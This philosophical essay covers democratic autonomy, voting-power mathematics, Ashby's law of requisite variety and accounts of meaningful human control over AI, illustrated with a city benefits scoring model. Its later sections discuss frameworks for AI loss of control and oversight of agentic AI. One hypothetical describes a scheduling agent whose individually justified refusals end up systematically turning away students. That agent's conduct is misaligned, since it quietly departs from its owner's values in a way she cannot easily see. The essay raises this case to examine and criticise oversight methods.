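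Kolodny argued that neither correspondence nor influence explains why democracy is valuable. Correspondence can't, because a dictator could also make the decisions citizens want. Influence can't either. Choosing a career or spouse matters to people's autonomy because the choice is up to them, but an election is never up to one voter. Kolodny concluded that the case for democracy rests on equality, because when everyone has the same opportunity to influence decisions, no citizen has to live as another's inferior.

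*Democracy and Social Equality* (Cox, 2022) examines an example from Kolodny of a society ruled by ascetic warriors, who distribute everything with perfect justice and gain nothing from their position. Kolodny thinks they still form a superior class. He finds three signs of hierarchy: some people have more power than others, some can generally expect others to obey them, or some have attributes, such as wealth or ancestry, that attract more consideration. Greater power and authority don't count if the people who have them are firmly disposed to hold back out of respect for what others are entitled to.

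Cox isn't convinced that the warriors are superior in any troubling sense. People with more power can use it to create inferiors, or to extract deference from anyone who fears it, and that is a good reason to want democracy. But on this view democracy is only a means of protecting equality, and a society could in principle be equal without it. Kolodny would have to reply that the warriors wrong people merely by having more power than they do.

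A different difficulty is that people are also equal when none of them has any power. In *The Possibility of Democratic Autonomy*, Lovett and Zuehl imagine a country that replaces its legislature with an algorithm, created by a reliable deity, that takes in current social conditions and produces perfectly just laws. Nobody ranks above anybody else, and the laws improve, yet Lovett and Zuehl think that citizens have lost something. Kolodny accepts a similar result about old constitutions, whose writers are dead and so can't be anyone's superiors. He thinks that if anything is wrong with living under their rules, it is only that the rules may work badly.

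Readers' discomfort may come partly from doubting that the algorithm would stay perfect, though the example assumes it would. Some discomfort seems to remain even without that doubt. People who agreed with all of the algorithm's laws could reasonably regret having had no part in making them.

### Joint authors

Lovett and Zuehl accept that no citizen controls what a state does. They reply to Kolodny that people can be authors of things they don't control, as members of a jazz quartet are joint authors of a performance. Raz called autonomous people part authors of their lives, and Lovett and Zuehl extend this idea to political life.

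Joint authorship starts with a joint intention. Suppose some residents want the city to drop its scoring model. They have a joint intention if each aims for the group to get rid of it together, each has a plan to contribute, the plans are compatible, and most would carry out their plans only if they thought enough others would do the same. They become joint authors of the result if this intention brings it about in the normal way. They probably wouldn't be joint authors if a wealthy admirer secretly arranged for everything they wanted to happen.

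The intention must also be authentic, so the endorsement theorists' questions about manipulation apply here too. The group also needs a range of options that its members regard as decent and importantly different. Lovett and Zuehl describe a country that elects a right-wing party, where a foreign power would have staged a coup if the Communists had won. The voters got the government they chose, but their authorship is impaired because they couldn't have had a Communist one. This requirement is close to Pettit's test of decisive preference, except that Lovett and Zuehl apply it to the group.

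They imagine that many Democrats in 1932 shared the aim of creating Social Security, the American public pension system, and voted for Franklin Roosevelt as their part in it. Those voters would then be joint authors of the programme when it became law in 1935. But many real voters in 1932 may have just wanted Herbert Hoover out of office, which would make them authors of his defeat and not of Social Security. Joint authorship may therefore be rarer than election results suggest.

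One vote in a country of 300 million has very little influence, but Lovett and Zuehl argue that this doesn't necessarily make the voter's authorship small. In their view, authorship depends on how much the joint intention contributed, not on each person's share of it. A member needs some influence, but it can be tiny, like that of one atom in a brick that breaks a window. Sharing an intention with millions of people doesn't weaken it, and usually makes it more effective.

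If joint authorship is enough for autonomy, it may seem that people would lose no autonomy if the whole country voted on whom each of them should marry. Lovett and Zuehl reply that people would often lose the vote, and could easily have lost even when they won, so their authorship would be less robust than if they chose for themselves. That seems correct, but it concedes a lot to those who think autonomy requires control. Joint authorship looks like the best available form of autonomy over things that people have to share, such as a swamp or a benefits system, but a poor substitute for individual control over anything else.

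People who lose votes are a harder problem, and Lovett and Zuehl accept that they have less self-government. But most losers have won before and still live under policies they helped to create. They may also be authors of a policy's general character. For example, British citizens who disagree about whether to spend £190 billion or £200 billion on the National Health Service can still be joint authors of its existence. By this reasoning, the claimant may be an author of housing benefit, which she has always voted for. But she isn't an author of the scoring model, which is the part of the system that stops her rent, and she never will be if claimants lose every vote about how the city checks them.

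### Whether voters know enough

Lovett (2020), in *Democratic Autonomy and the Shortcomings of Citizens*, argues that people choose less autonomously when they choose in ignorance or when their opinions come from others in the wrong way. In a 1954 survey, more than half of the Americans asked couldn't name any branch of their government. Larry Bartels estimated how Americans would have voted in presidential elections between 1972 and 1996 if they had been fully informed. On average, a voter's actual probability of choosing a given candidate differed from the informed figure by about ten percentage points. If people had voted at random, the difference would have been only twenty points.

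Voters also take their opinions from politicians. Before the first presidential debate of 2000, about 70% of the American public favoured letting people invest their Social Security contributions in the stock market. George W. Bush supported the idea in the debate and Al Gore opposed it. Almost all of Gore's strongest supporters who learned his position then adopted it. Lovett thinks this kind of influence usually works through motivated reasoning, in which people interpret evidence to favour their own side. If so, politicians are exploiting voters' irrationality, and the resulting opinions aren't fully the voters' own.

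Equality could not solve these problems, since a country of equally ignorant voters would be no better. Handing decisions to experts would not make citizens more autonomous either, but Lovett says they lose less autonomy by doing so if they already have little.

Lovett's argument is conditional, and the evidence is mostly American and decades old. Quizzes may also test the wrong things, since on Lovett's account voters need the knowledge that helps them tell which option fits their core values. The claimant may be unable to name a city councillor but still know exactly what happens to a family when its rent goes unpaid for a month.

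Walter Lippmann, an American journalist, had made a similar case against voters in *The Phantom Public* (1925), which attacked the ideal of the "sovereign and omnicompetent citizen". He argued that modern society had become too complex for citizens to meet that ideal, and admitted that he couldn't keep up himself, although public affairs were his profession. He thought insiders should run things. The public should step in only when insiders couldn't settle a dispute, and then back one side based on simple signs, such as which side was willing to submit to an inquiry.

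The philosopher John Dewey agreed with much of this diagnosis but rejected the conclusion. In *The Public and Its Problems* (1927), he argued that nobody had ever needed to be omnicompetent, because knowledge belongs to people who communicate and not to isolated individuals. Citizens have to be able to judge what other people's findings mean for their common concerns, but they don't have to carry out the investigations themselves. Dewey compared experts to shoemakers, who know best how to mend a shoe but need the wearer to tell them where it pinches. Experts who stopped hearing from the public would become a class with its own interests and lose the knowledge they needed. He concluded that complexity made participation more necessary, and that the remedy was better inquiry, publicity and debate.

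Dewey makes a good argument against rule by experts, but it supports a role for ordinary people in reporting the effects of policies more clearly than a role in deciding them. It also assumes that people who are harmed can trace the harm to its source. The claimant knows that the city has stopped her rent but not why, and a household that the city underpays may not know that anything is wrong. Dewey would presumably reply that someone should investigate and publish the results, but he said much less about who would make the council listen.

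### Who should take part

Dewey defined a public as everyone whom other people's dealings affect indirectly, but seriously enough that someone ought to look after the consequences. This is close to the all-affected principle. In *Self-Determination and the All-Affected Principle*, Stilz defines that principle as the view that everyone affected by a decision should have a right to participate in the procedure governing it. Participation here means a vote or some other direct influence. A chance to plead one's case isn't enough, because a benevolent monarch might grant that to subjects who have no power.

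The principle seems to include far too many people. Robert Nozick imagined four men who propose to the same woman. Her decision will greatly affect all of them, but nobody thinks that the five should vote on whom she marries. Stilz makes the same point about institutions. In 2016, Harvard University turned down 35,315 applicants, and giving them a say in admissions would probably have meant admitting them all. Being affected by a decision gives a person a claim to consideration but only sometimes to a vote, so before using the principle we need to know which decisions people and groups have a right to make by themselves.

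A vote might not help the people most affected. Stilz imagines factories in Peru whose smoke drifts into Bolivia. If 30 million Peruvians and 10 million Bolivians voted together, and the Peruvians wanted to keep the jobs, the smoke would continue. An international commission to which the Bolivians could appeal might protect them better, though it would give them no direct influence. The claimant is in much the same position and might reasonably prefer a good tribunal to a vote, but she would then be choosing protection over self-government.

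Stilz's own view is a collective version of the endorsement account. People are self-determining when they value the group they belong to and share its commitments about how to run things, even if they dislike particular decisions. Stilz often disagrees with colleagues about whom to hire, but would feel disrespected if the dean overruled them, even in favor of the candidate Stilz preferred. Voting isn't enough for this kind of self-determination. If the United States had annexed its zone of occupied Germany after a referendum in which Americans outvoted Germans, the Germans would not have governed themselves, even though they all had a vote.

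More controversially, Stilz thinks voting isn't necessary either, because a people could freely agree to defer to a wise monarch. This sounds like the contented slave on a national scale, so Stilz requires basic liberties, free discussion and some way for the people to withdraw their authorisation. Lovett and Zuehl would say that such a people author the decision to have a monarch but not what the monarch does. That seems right, and the distinction matters more as the monarch makes more of the decisions.

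### Choosing under general rules

The economist Friedrich Hayek thought arguments like these confused freedom with a share of power. In *The Constitution of Liberty* (1960), he defined freedom as not being subject to coercion by another person's arbitrary will. He argued that people may be perfectly free without a vote, such as resident foreigners and the inhabitants of Washington, D.C., and that voters may elect a tyrant.

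Hayek's view was partly a response to complexity. If tin becomes scarce, its price rises, and thousands of manufacturers use less of it without knowing whether a mine has closed or somebody has found a new use for the metal, and without anybody deciding who will go without. Hayek thought no assembly or ministry could gather the knowledge needed to direct such an order, and that trying would put everyone under the will of the people in charge. Dewey wanted publics to understand the consequences of their dealings well enough to manage them, but Hayek thought people should follow general rules that apply equally to everyone. People would know these rules in advance and could treat them much like the laws of nature, while using their own knowledge to pursue their own plans.

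By this standard, the scoring model is a problem because the claimant can't plan around it. Suppose the city announced that it would check every claim in which income had changed by more than a fifth since the previous month. The city might check her more often, but she would know when to expect it and could keep her payslips ready. That would be a real gain in freedom, and it wouldn't require her to attend any meetings.

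But somebody chose the figure of a fifth, and it mainly affects people with irregular shifts. Hayek admitted that general rules can restrict liberty severely. When a rule singles out a class of people, he wanted it to have support both inside and outside that class. It is hard to see how anyone could confirm that support without asking the people concerned, so his view seems to require some participation. His view also fits markets better than benefits offices, because nobody controls the price of tin, while the city decides whose rent to withhold.

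### Taking part without power

Lovett and Zuehl argue that people can take part in an action without being its joint authors. They deny that the labourers who built the pyramids were joint authors of what they did, and they say the same of the American privates who helped to liberate France, even though the privates presumably shared their generals' goal. A labourer who tried to organise his fellows to build something else would have faced execution, and a private who urged his comrades to invade Belgium instead would have faced a court martial. Neither group could coordinate safely, so neither had any other option as a group.

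A critic could object that participation matters only when it brings control, and so isn't a separate account of autonomy. This is partly right, because Lovett and Zuehl do require that the group be able to get a different outcome. But they don't require this of any single member, unlike Wolff, who wanted to give everyone a veto. The objection is much stronger against forms of participation in which even the group can't change anything. Claimants might feel better after such a hearing, and experiments can measure whether they do, but they would have no part in governing the city, just as the privates had no part in planning the invasion.

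The panel of thirty claimants who review the city's model could do better than this. They would need to see the model's error rates, including those for people with irregular wages. They would have to meet while the council was still willing to drop the model, because two vendors' versions of the same score would give them little to choose between. They would also need to know that criticising the department couldn't affect their own claims.

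Even then, most claimants wouldn't be on the panel. Lovett and Zuehl make this objection to choosing legislators by lottery. Authorship requires an actual causal connection between what people want and what happens, so it isn't enough that other citizens would have reached the same conclusions if they had been in the room. Thirty people chosen at random might make excellent decisions, but the remaining households would still have had no part in them. If claimants elected the panel's members and could replace them, their own intentions would begin to affect its decisions.

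## Mathematical models of influence and control

A person can be a joint author of what a group does while having only a tiny influence on it. The size of that influence depends on the voting rule and on how everyone else votes. A voter can also be on the winning side without having made any difference. Mathematical models therefore calculate separately how often people get their way and how often their own choice decides the result.

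### The chance of casting the deciding vote

In 1946 Lionel Penrose defined voting power as the probability that one person's vote changes the result when everyone else votes at random. John Banzhaf independently worked out the same measure in 1965, as *Square root voting in the Council of the European Union* (2007) notes. *The Blocker Postulates for Measures of Voting Power* (2022) explains that the Penrose-Banzhaf measure assumes votes are independent and each voter is equally likely to choose either option.

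Suppose three councillors vote on whether a city should keep its scoring model for benefits. If each is equally likely to vote either way, a councillor has a 0.5 chance of deciding the result, because the other two disagree in two of the four possible cases. With any odd number of voters n, a voter decides the result only if the others split evenly. When n is large, the chance of that is about √(2/(πn)), so quadrupling the number of voters roughly halves it. The square root appears because the typical gap between two sides voting at random grows in proportion to √n, which makes an exact tie less likely.

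A voter who decides the result always gets their way, and one who doesn't still agrees with the result half the time, by luck. A voter's chance of getting their way is therefore one half plus half their chance of deciding the result.

| Number of voters | Chance of deciding | Chance of getting one's way |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.5 | 0.75 |
| 101 | about 0.08 | about 0.54 |
| 1,000,001 | about 0.0008 | about 0.5004 |

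Under these assumptions, someone who doesn't vote still gets the outcome they prefer half the time, so *Voting in the European Union* measures influence by how far the chance of success exceeds one half. In the largest electorate, voting raises that chance from 0.5 to 0.5004.

Wolff's rule of unanimity scores even lower on this measure. One of 101 voters decides the outcome only when the other 100 all vote in favour, which has a probability of about 8 in 10³¹. Anyone who opposes a law is certain to stop it, but the score is low because somebody else would nearly always have stopped it anyway. Wolff cared about having the veto, while the measure counts only cases where using it changes the outcome.

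### When other voters lean one way

Real voters don't choose by coin toss, so suppose that one person votes on the scoring model with 100 others, each of whom independently has a 60% chance of supporting it. The chance that the others split evenly, which would make her vote decisive, falls from about 8% with coin tosses to about 1%. This chance is the same whether she supports or opposes the model, because it depends only on how the others vote. But a supporter gets her way about 98% of the time, and an opponent about 3% of the time. With a million other voters, each with a 51% chance of supporting the model, the chance of casting the deciding vote is roughly 1 in 10⁹⁰, while a supporter is practically certain to get her way.

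Even averaged over many votes, a voter's chance of getting their way does not track their chance of deciding the outcome. *Effectiveness, Decisiveness and Success in Weighted Voting Systems* (Kirsch, 2017) examines a model in which all voters share the same probability of voting yes, and that probability is equally likely to be anything from 0% to 100%. With n voters, each voter's chance of deciding is exactly 1/n, but their chance of getting their way stays at about three quarters however large the electorate is. If the shared probability is 70%, the yes side almost always wins in a large electorate, and a typical voter is on that side 70% of the time. Averaging over all possible probabilities gives 75%. In an electorate of 1,000,001, a voter therefore has a smaller chance of deciding than under the Penrose-Banzhaf assumptions (about one in a million instead of one in 1,250) but a much larger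 chance of getting their way.

Results of American and European elections also fit 1/n better than the square-root rule, which overestimates how often large elections are close. The choice of rule matters when countries vote as blocs, as in the Council of the European Union. To give all citizens equal influence, a country with four times the population of another should have twice the voting weight under Penrose's rule, but four times the weight if a voter's chance of deciding a national election falls as 1/n.

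Defenders of the measure can reply that it assesses rules regardless of who lives under them. People who write a constitution don't know what future citizens will want, so it makes some sense for them to ignore opinions. That reasoning applies less well to the claimant, who has a fair idea of what her neighbours think of benefit fraud.

Organising gives a minority control of a vote only when everyone else is closely divided. Suppose the city has 500,001 voters, and 40,000 claimants agree to vote together against the model. If everyone else voted independently at even odds, the two sides among them would usually differ by fewer than 1,500 votes, and the claimants would win practically every time. But if 55% of the others support the model, its supporters lead by about 46,000 votes before the claimants' votes are counted, so the claimants practically always lose.

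The political theorist Brian Barry defined power as the ability to change outcomes in the direction one wants, and distinguished it from luck. *Power and luck* (2012) criticises this distinction. Some philosophers conclude that members of a permanent minority are unlucky but no less powerful than anyone else. That is true of each individual voter, since a supporter and an opponent have the same chance of deciding the outcome. But "luck" is an odd word for it, because the minority will lose next year for the same reason it lost this year.

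### Comparing what people could have had

The idea of a deciding vote also applies outside elections. *Power and freedom in mechanisms* (Basteck and Lojkine, 2025) describes a person's influence as a menu of all the results they could bring about by stating different preferences while everyone else's stay the same. A deciding voter's menu contains both "yes" and "no", while any other voter's contains only one. The paper defines freedom as people's influence over their own results, and power as their influence over other people's.

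A person can be satisfied with a menu of one item, like the slave of a benevolent master, but Basteck and Lojkine prove that this can't happen systematically. They compare arrangements in which nobody gains by misstating their preferences, and assume that any possible result might be the person's favourite. Under these conditions, one arrangement serves a person at least as well as another, whatever she and everyone else want, if and only if her menu under the first always includes everything on her menu under the second.

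To prove this, first suppose the new menu includes everything on the old one. Then she can't do worse, because she always gets the best item available. Now suppose the new menu lacks something from the old one. She might have wanted exactly that item, and she would then be worse off. Berlin's argument about the prisoner who learns to like prison works in much the same way.

The result depends on assuming that people might want anything. Basteck and Lojkine give the example of a person who might prefer *a* or *b* but always ranks *c* last. An arrangement that gives her whichever of *a* and *b* she prefers is clearly better than one that always gives her *c*, even though it removes *c* from her menu. Critics who see no value in being free to starve can say that starving is like *c*. The theorem therefore can't settle their dispute with Pettit, but it shows that they disagree about which possible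 preferences should count.

Giving people more control over their own results can also give them more power over each other. Suppose four households each need one of four flats. If they choose in a fixed order, each household can at most switch another between two flats, but the last household never has a choice. If each household instead starts with a flat and they trade in rings, each taking its favourite among those still available, every household can choose freely among all four flats for some combination of the others' preferences. But sometimes one household's preferences determine which of the four flats another gets. Basteck and Lojkine prove that, with four or more people, no efficient rule can combine the advantages of both methods if it also prevents groups from gaining by misstating their preferences.

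This power isn't necessarily domination, since the households are only trying to get good flats for themselves. Menus also miss some cases of domination. If Natasha's guardians always order what she would have chosen, every option stays on her menu. The official who favours polite claimants also leaves every option on theirs. To detect the domination, we would have to consider that the guardians or the official might change their minds, but a menu takes the arrangement as fixed.

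### How many responses a controller needs

The official, by contrast, has too few ways to respond. W. Ross Ashby, a British psychiatrist who helped found cybernetics (the study of control in machines and living things), analysed this problem in 1956 as a game. A disturbance occurs, a controller sees it and chooses a response, and the disturbance and response together determine the result. Ashby assumed that, under any single response, different disturbances lead to different results. By his law of requisite variety, the number of different results then can't be smaller than the number of disturbances divided by the number of responses.

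Suppose claims arrive with 20 kinds of mistake, such as a rent increase entered twice or a missing payslip, and the official can only approve or reject them. Ashby assumes that the same response to two different kinds of mistake never produces the same result, so with two responses, each result can cover at most two kinds of mistake. The 20 kinds of mistake must therefore lead to at least 10 different results, even if the official has perfect judgement. If only one result is the correct payment, the official can reach it for at most two kinds of mistake. A third response, such as correcting the income figure, would lower the minimum to seven results. Getting the same result every time would take at least 20 responses.

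The assumption matters a great deal because, if the city records only whether it paid, approving every claim gives the same result every time and one response is enough. The assumption is plausible only if the city describes results in more detail, for instance by how far each payment is from the correct amount. Even then, different mistakes might lead to the same error. If up to five kinds of mistake could produce the same result under each response, the minimum would fall from 10 to two.

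Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, called the law "a limited tautology" and warned that treating it as an empirical truth could make designers miss options. Ashby had already accepted that the law does not depend on experiment, since it is a fact about how a table can be arranged. Dewhurst's warning about design is more useful. For example, the city could average each claimant's income over three months. Irregular shifts would then cause fewer mistakes, and the official would need fewer responses.

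The law also limits only how well the best possible reviewer can do. Real reviewers may do much worse, and experiments are needed to measure how they perform.

### Setting goals and achieving them

Ashby's table and Penrose's formula both leave out agenda-setting, because they apply only after somebody has drawn up the options. If the council let citizens vote on whether to investigate 200 or 300 claims a month, each voter would have as much measured power as in a vote on scrapping the model, even though nobody could vote to scrap it. Similarly, somebody decided that the official could only approve or reject.

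In *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026) try to include this earlier stage by defining control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals that aren't foregone conclusions, and to achieve them reliably. People don't control the sunrise, for example, because it will happen whatever they do, and they don't control the outcome of a lottery because they can't reliably win.

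The framework sets four conditions for a person or group to be in control. They must be able to set goals and change them. They need a working control loop, in which they repeatedly sense what is happening, decide what to do and act. They also need requisite variety, meaning a wide enough range of responses to handle the situations they face. Finally, the people and machines they rely on must have goals that fit well enough with their own.

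A council that wants to pay every household the right amount could fail to meet any one of these conditions. It might be too deadlocked to set a policy. Its records might show only overpayments. Chin and colleagues give a similar example of a bus company that plans its routes with data from an app that few elderly passengers use. The official might be able only to approve or reject claims, or might have the power to correct them but never use it. Chin and colleagues distinguish what a system can do from what it will do, and only the second counts towards requisite variety. Finally, the department might be trying to maximise money recovered per hour instead.

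If the official could correct claims freely, the city could deal with more kinds of mistake, but the official would also have more opportunities to pursue aims the council doesn't share.

Chin and colleagues also argue that control can be lost at one level and kept at another. If a driver loses control of a truck, the delivery company may still deliver the goods in another, but it could not if an earthquake stopped most of its drivers. The *Titanic* could have stayed afloat with four of its watertight compartments flooded, but the iceberg ruptured five. In the benefits city, the department could meet its targets for the year even if an official mishandled one file and left the claimant short of a month's rent. The department would still be in control, so it is always necessary to ask who has control as well as at what level.

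Chin and colleagues therefore think people could keep control of what they care about, such as a reliable food supply, without directly controlling AI systems. People could also lose control without any AI gaining it, for example if fake evidence made with AI swamped the courts. The view is close to Pettit's, because it allows others to do the work as long as people reliably get what they set out to get.

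However, Chin and colleagues' account has a weakness that Pettit tried to avoid. It treats changing one's goals as part of staying in control. One of their examples is a job applicant who, after many rejections, gives up on finding work and decides to claim unemployment benefits or retire early. That may be sensible, but a prisoner who decides to like prison also changes his goals to fit his situation. Raz's man in the pit could count as in control if he wanted only to scratch his ear, since he can reliably do it. Chin and colleagues could reply that he also has a higher goal, getting out, over which he has no control. But if he gave up that goal too, he would meet their conditions for control.

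They acknowledge that their definition doesn't concern whether goals are good, and that people may not have consciously chosen the values behind their goals. By that definition, the city's voters could meet their target for money recovered per hour every year and be fully in control, even if the goal would fail Christman's test of whether it is really their own.

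## Philosophical accounts of human control over AI systems

Chin and colleagues count people as in control if they can set goals and reliably achieve them. Philosophers who write about AI usually ask instead for "meaningful human control", which means that an AI system responds to the right human reasons and that somebody is responsible for what it does.

The phrase "meaningful human control" comes from arguments about autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without further human involvement. Liu and Xu (2025), in *Human-controllable AI*, trace it to a 2013 report by the campaign group Article 36. Within a year, diplomats were using it at the United Nations. Many governments agreed that people must keep control of such weapons, but nobody had said exactly what that meant. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, tried to define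 it in a way that engineers could design for. They thought having a person "in the loop" clearly wasn't enough, since that person's whole job might be to press a button when a light comes on.

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's definition of meaningful human control adapts a theory of moral responsibility by the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza. On this theory, people control an action if the process that led to it responds to reasons and is their own. A man with a severe fear of open spaces may see that someone in the street needs help and still be unable to go out, so his behaviour doesn't respond to a reason he recognises. Someone who settles an important matter by tossing a coin has to accept the blame for the result, because they chose the method and so the process is their own. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven turned these two conditions into tests for whole systems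 of people and machines.

### Tracking and tracing

The first test, tracking, is whether a system would behave differently if the relevant human reasons, or the facts that matter to them, were different. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven give the example of software that learned to tell wolves from huskies in photographs. It seemed to work perfectly, but it was detecting snow, because most of the wolves in its training photographs stood in snow, and so it would have labeled a husky in snow a wolf.

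In the benefits city, irregular wages have the same role as the snow. The city wants to open a file when a household may have been overpaid, but the claimant gets a high score because her wages are irregular, although she reports every shift correctly. The model therefore doesn't track the city's reason for checking her, even if many of the other files it selects do contain overpayments.

Tracking also has to work when people change their minds. Suppose the council decides that leaving a family without rent money is worse than overpaying it slightly. If the system tracks the council's reasons, the city will now keep paying while it looks into small discrepancies. This is close to Pettit's requirement that a preference be decisive whatever its content, although Pettit meant the preferences of the person whose freedom is at stake, and a system can track anybody's reasons.

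The second test is tracing. At least one person who helps to design or use the system must understand what it can do, what effects it may have, and that others may rightly hold them responsible for those effects. This person may have acted long before the harm. A drunk driver may be unable to control the car when it crashes, but we trace responsibility back to the decision to drink.

A responsibility gap opens when nobody passes this test. In Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven's example, programmers know a weapon's limits but assume that commanders will allow for them, while the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon. The benefits city could easily have the same problem. The vendor's analyst knows that irregular wages raise scores and expects officials to allow for this. The official accepts responsibility for each decision but thinks a high score means somebody has found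 signs of fraud. Although both are conscientious and the official is in the loop, the claimant loses her rent and the system fails both tests.

Tracing goes further than Winner's account of scattered blame because it specifies what one person has to know. But the definition is too easy to meet. An analyst could understand the model and accept the blame for it, yet have no way of getting the department to change it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven write that tracing is supposed to ensure that somebody is able and motivated to prevent harm, so they would probably want to exclude this case. To do so, they would have to add to the definition that the person must have the authority to get the model changed.

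### Control when nobody intervenes

Some critics of autonomous weapons insist that a person must decide on each attack shortly before it happens. The legal scholar Mark Roorda argues instead that commanders keep enough control if they follow proper targeting procedures before they launch the weapon. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven agree with Roorda that people can control something from a distance in time and space. But they doubt that existing procedures are enough, because a general would have to judge, among other things, how accurate the weapon is, whether the enemy could tamper with its software and whether staff could switch it off in time.

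The city could also have control over its benefits software without anybody intervening. Suppose the software detects duplicate rent increases, corrects them, notifies the household and continues paying, but sends every other discrepancy to an official. The head of the department knows what the software can't detect, set its limits with that in mind and would change them if the council's priorities changed. On this account, the city has meaningful control over thousands of corrections that nobody looks at, and less control over the 200 files that the official reads every month.

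Baum, Kiener and colleagues (2026), in *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI*, apply this idea to AI agents, which carry out long series of actions on someone's behalf. Approving every action would defeat the purpose of having an agent, but people who only look at overall results may discover harm too late. In their example, an agent handles dozens of messages an hour for the head of a research group. It has a good reason for each meeting it declines, such as a full diary. Over a week, however, most of the people it turns away are students, because students tend to ask at short notice. The head of the group cares about teaching and would be unhappy with this pattern if she saw it.

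Baum and colleagues distinguish proximal reasons, such as the full diary, from distal reasons, such as the commitment to teach. The agent can respond perfectly to proximal reasons while ignoring distal ones. They therefore want its owner to write down in advance what the agent is for, what it may not do, which values it should weigh and when it must hand a matter back to her. Afterwards she inspects the records and revises her instructions.

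This seems sensible, but it relies heavily on the inspection. Students who are politely refused may not complain, and each refusal will look fine in the records. The benefits office would have the same problem, because every investigation of an irregular worker might seem reasonable until somebody counted how many of the 200 households had irregular wages.

### Whose reasons should count

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven require only that the reasons a system tracks be human ones. They describe a commander who knows that a weapon can't obey the laws of war and uses it for an unlawful attack. The weapon does what the commander wants and the commander is clearly to blame, so the weapon is under meaningful human control. Similarly, if the head of the benefits department wants to recover as much money as possible and doesn't care who goes without rent, a model that flags the claimant may track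 the head's reasons very well. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept this because they offer meaningful human control as a necessary but not sufficient condition for acceptable systems. Such control may therefore protect the claimant less than the term suggests.

The philosopher Herman Veluwenkamp argued that systems should track the reasons people actually have, which may differ from the ones that motivate them. The head of the department has a reason to care about evictions even if he or she never thinks about them. This is an improvement, but Veluwenkamp saw a problem with it. Many consequentialists think that if something makes the world better, everyone has a reason to do it. In that case, the official, the vendor and a passer-by all have the same reason to prevent an eviction, so we can't tell who is responsible by looking at whose reasons the system tracks.

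Baum and colleagues answer that people have particular reasons because of their roles. The head of the research group has a reason to make time for her own students that a stranger doesn't have. This helps to identify who is responsible, but it helps the claimant less, because the city defines the official's role and could define it as recovering money. Baum and colleagues also say that others must be able to challenge the owner's instructions. They say less about how, but a right to challenge them would probably help the claimant more than tracking would.

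In *Human Freedom in the Age of AI*, Santoni de Sio (2024) identifies three risks to freedom. Employers may use AI to dominate and exploit workers, people may become less able to control their own decisions and take responsibility for them, and governments and technology companies may gain more power to steer political debate. The book's remedies include designing AI that promotes workers' freedom and encouraging active, inclusive participation in democracy.

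The 2018 definition isn't enough to address the first and third risks. Suppose the claimant's shifts are irregular because her employer uses scheduling software that tracks her manager's reasons and that the manager fully understands. The benefits model then treats her irregular income as a warning sign. Even if both systems were under meaningful human control, she would have very little say over her schedule or her ability to pay rent. Steering political debate causes a problem earlier, by influencing the reasons a system tracks. If a company has shaped what voters think about benefit fraud, a model that tracks the voters' reasons is partly tracking the company's. Participation doesn't remove that problem, but it gives the people who take part in decisions some chance to hear from claimants.

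### The autonomy of people who use AI

Meaningful human control is a property of systems, but other philosophers start with the people who use AI or live with its decisions. Prunkl (2023), in *Human autonomy in the age of artificial intelligence*, observed that official guidelines all include a commitment to protect autonomy but use the term in different senses. Some are meant to prevent manipulation, and others to preserve people's power to decide. A rule against manipulative advertising, for example, doesn't help a passenger who can't override a driverless car.

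Prunkl separates authenticity, which means that people's values and motives are their own, from agency, which means that people can act on those values and have meaningful options. AI can damage authenticity when recommendations gradually narrow what people want, and agency when a biased algorithm keeps people from getting health care. The claimant's problem is mainly with agency, because she knows that she wants to pay her rent.

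This distinction affects what evidence a city should collect. Prunkl follows Christman's endorsement account and concludes that watching how people behave can't show whether a system manipulates them. Somebody has to ask people whether they endorse their decisions on reflection. To assess agency, the city would have to list the options its system closes off and defend its view of which ones matter.

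*AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy* (Laitinen and Sahlgren, 2021) divides autonomy more finely, into six dimensions. Each suggests a different way the benefits office could fail the claimant.

| Dimension | How the office could fail her |
|---|---|
| Capacities | It never explains its rules, so she can't learn to plan around them |
| Duties that others owe her | Staff think she has no right to decide anything about her claim |
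| Respect from others | The official ignores her account of her own income |
| Self-respect | She starts to believe that people like her can't manage money |
| Resources | The city withholds her rent |
| Exercise | She gives up making plans and does whatever the office suggests |

A list like this is useful because fixing one problem can leave the others unsolved. If the city paid her during investigations, she would have the resources but might still feel like a suspect. Laitinen and Sahlgren don't say how to weigh the dimensions against each other, though they sensibly note that some interferences matter much more than others. Losing religious freedom, for example, affects a person's autonomy far more than having to stop at a red light.

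They also consider how a machine could owe anybody respect. A clock ought to show the right time, they argue, although it has no duty to do so. Similarly, an AI system ought to be one that doesn't obstruct people's autonomy, but the duties belong to those who design, sell and use it. Their account of what a system ought to be like begins with its effects on the people it could harm. It therefore includes the claimant from the start, whereas an account of whether the city controls its model can leave her out altogether.

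*Autonomy by Design* (Buijsman, Carter and Bermúdez, 2025) focuses more on people like the official, who make decisions with an AI system's help. The paper argues that people can lose autonomy in one area of skill while keeping it in the rest of their lives. To be autonomous in an area, people need the skilled competence to make informed judgements, and they need to form their own values about the work.

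Competence with a tool includes knowing when to doubt it. Radiologists learn that a scan will be inaccurate if the patient doesn't hold their breath, and they can see this happening and pause the scan. Users of AI systems usually get no such warning. The official sees the same high score for an honest shift worker as for someone who hides income. Skills may also fade with time. Buijsman and colleagues cite research in which auditors who had mostly worked with decision software did worse at audit tasks than others with similar experience.

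Values can change without anyone noticing. In an experiment by Jakesch and colleagues, which Buijsman and colleagues describe, people wrote posts about whether social media is good for society, using a writing assistant biased towards one answer. Their posts leaned towards that answer, and so did the opinions they gave afterwards. Only 10% noticed the bias when it matched their existing opinion, and 30% when it didn't. The official could similarly come to think of irregular wages as suspicious without ever having decided to.

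Buijsman and colleagues think that a change in values can be authentic only if the person could become aware of it, because otherwise they can't judge whether it fits who they are. This requirement is plausible but weak, since people can become aware of almost anything if somebody points it out. The experiment shows that most people didn't notice the bias, but it doesn't show that they couldn't have. It also can't show whether their new opinions lasted.

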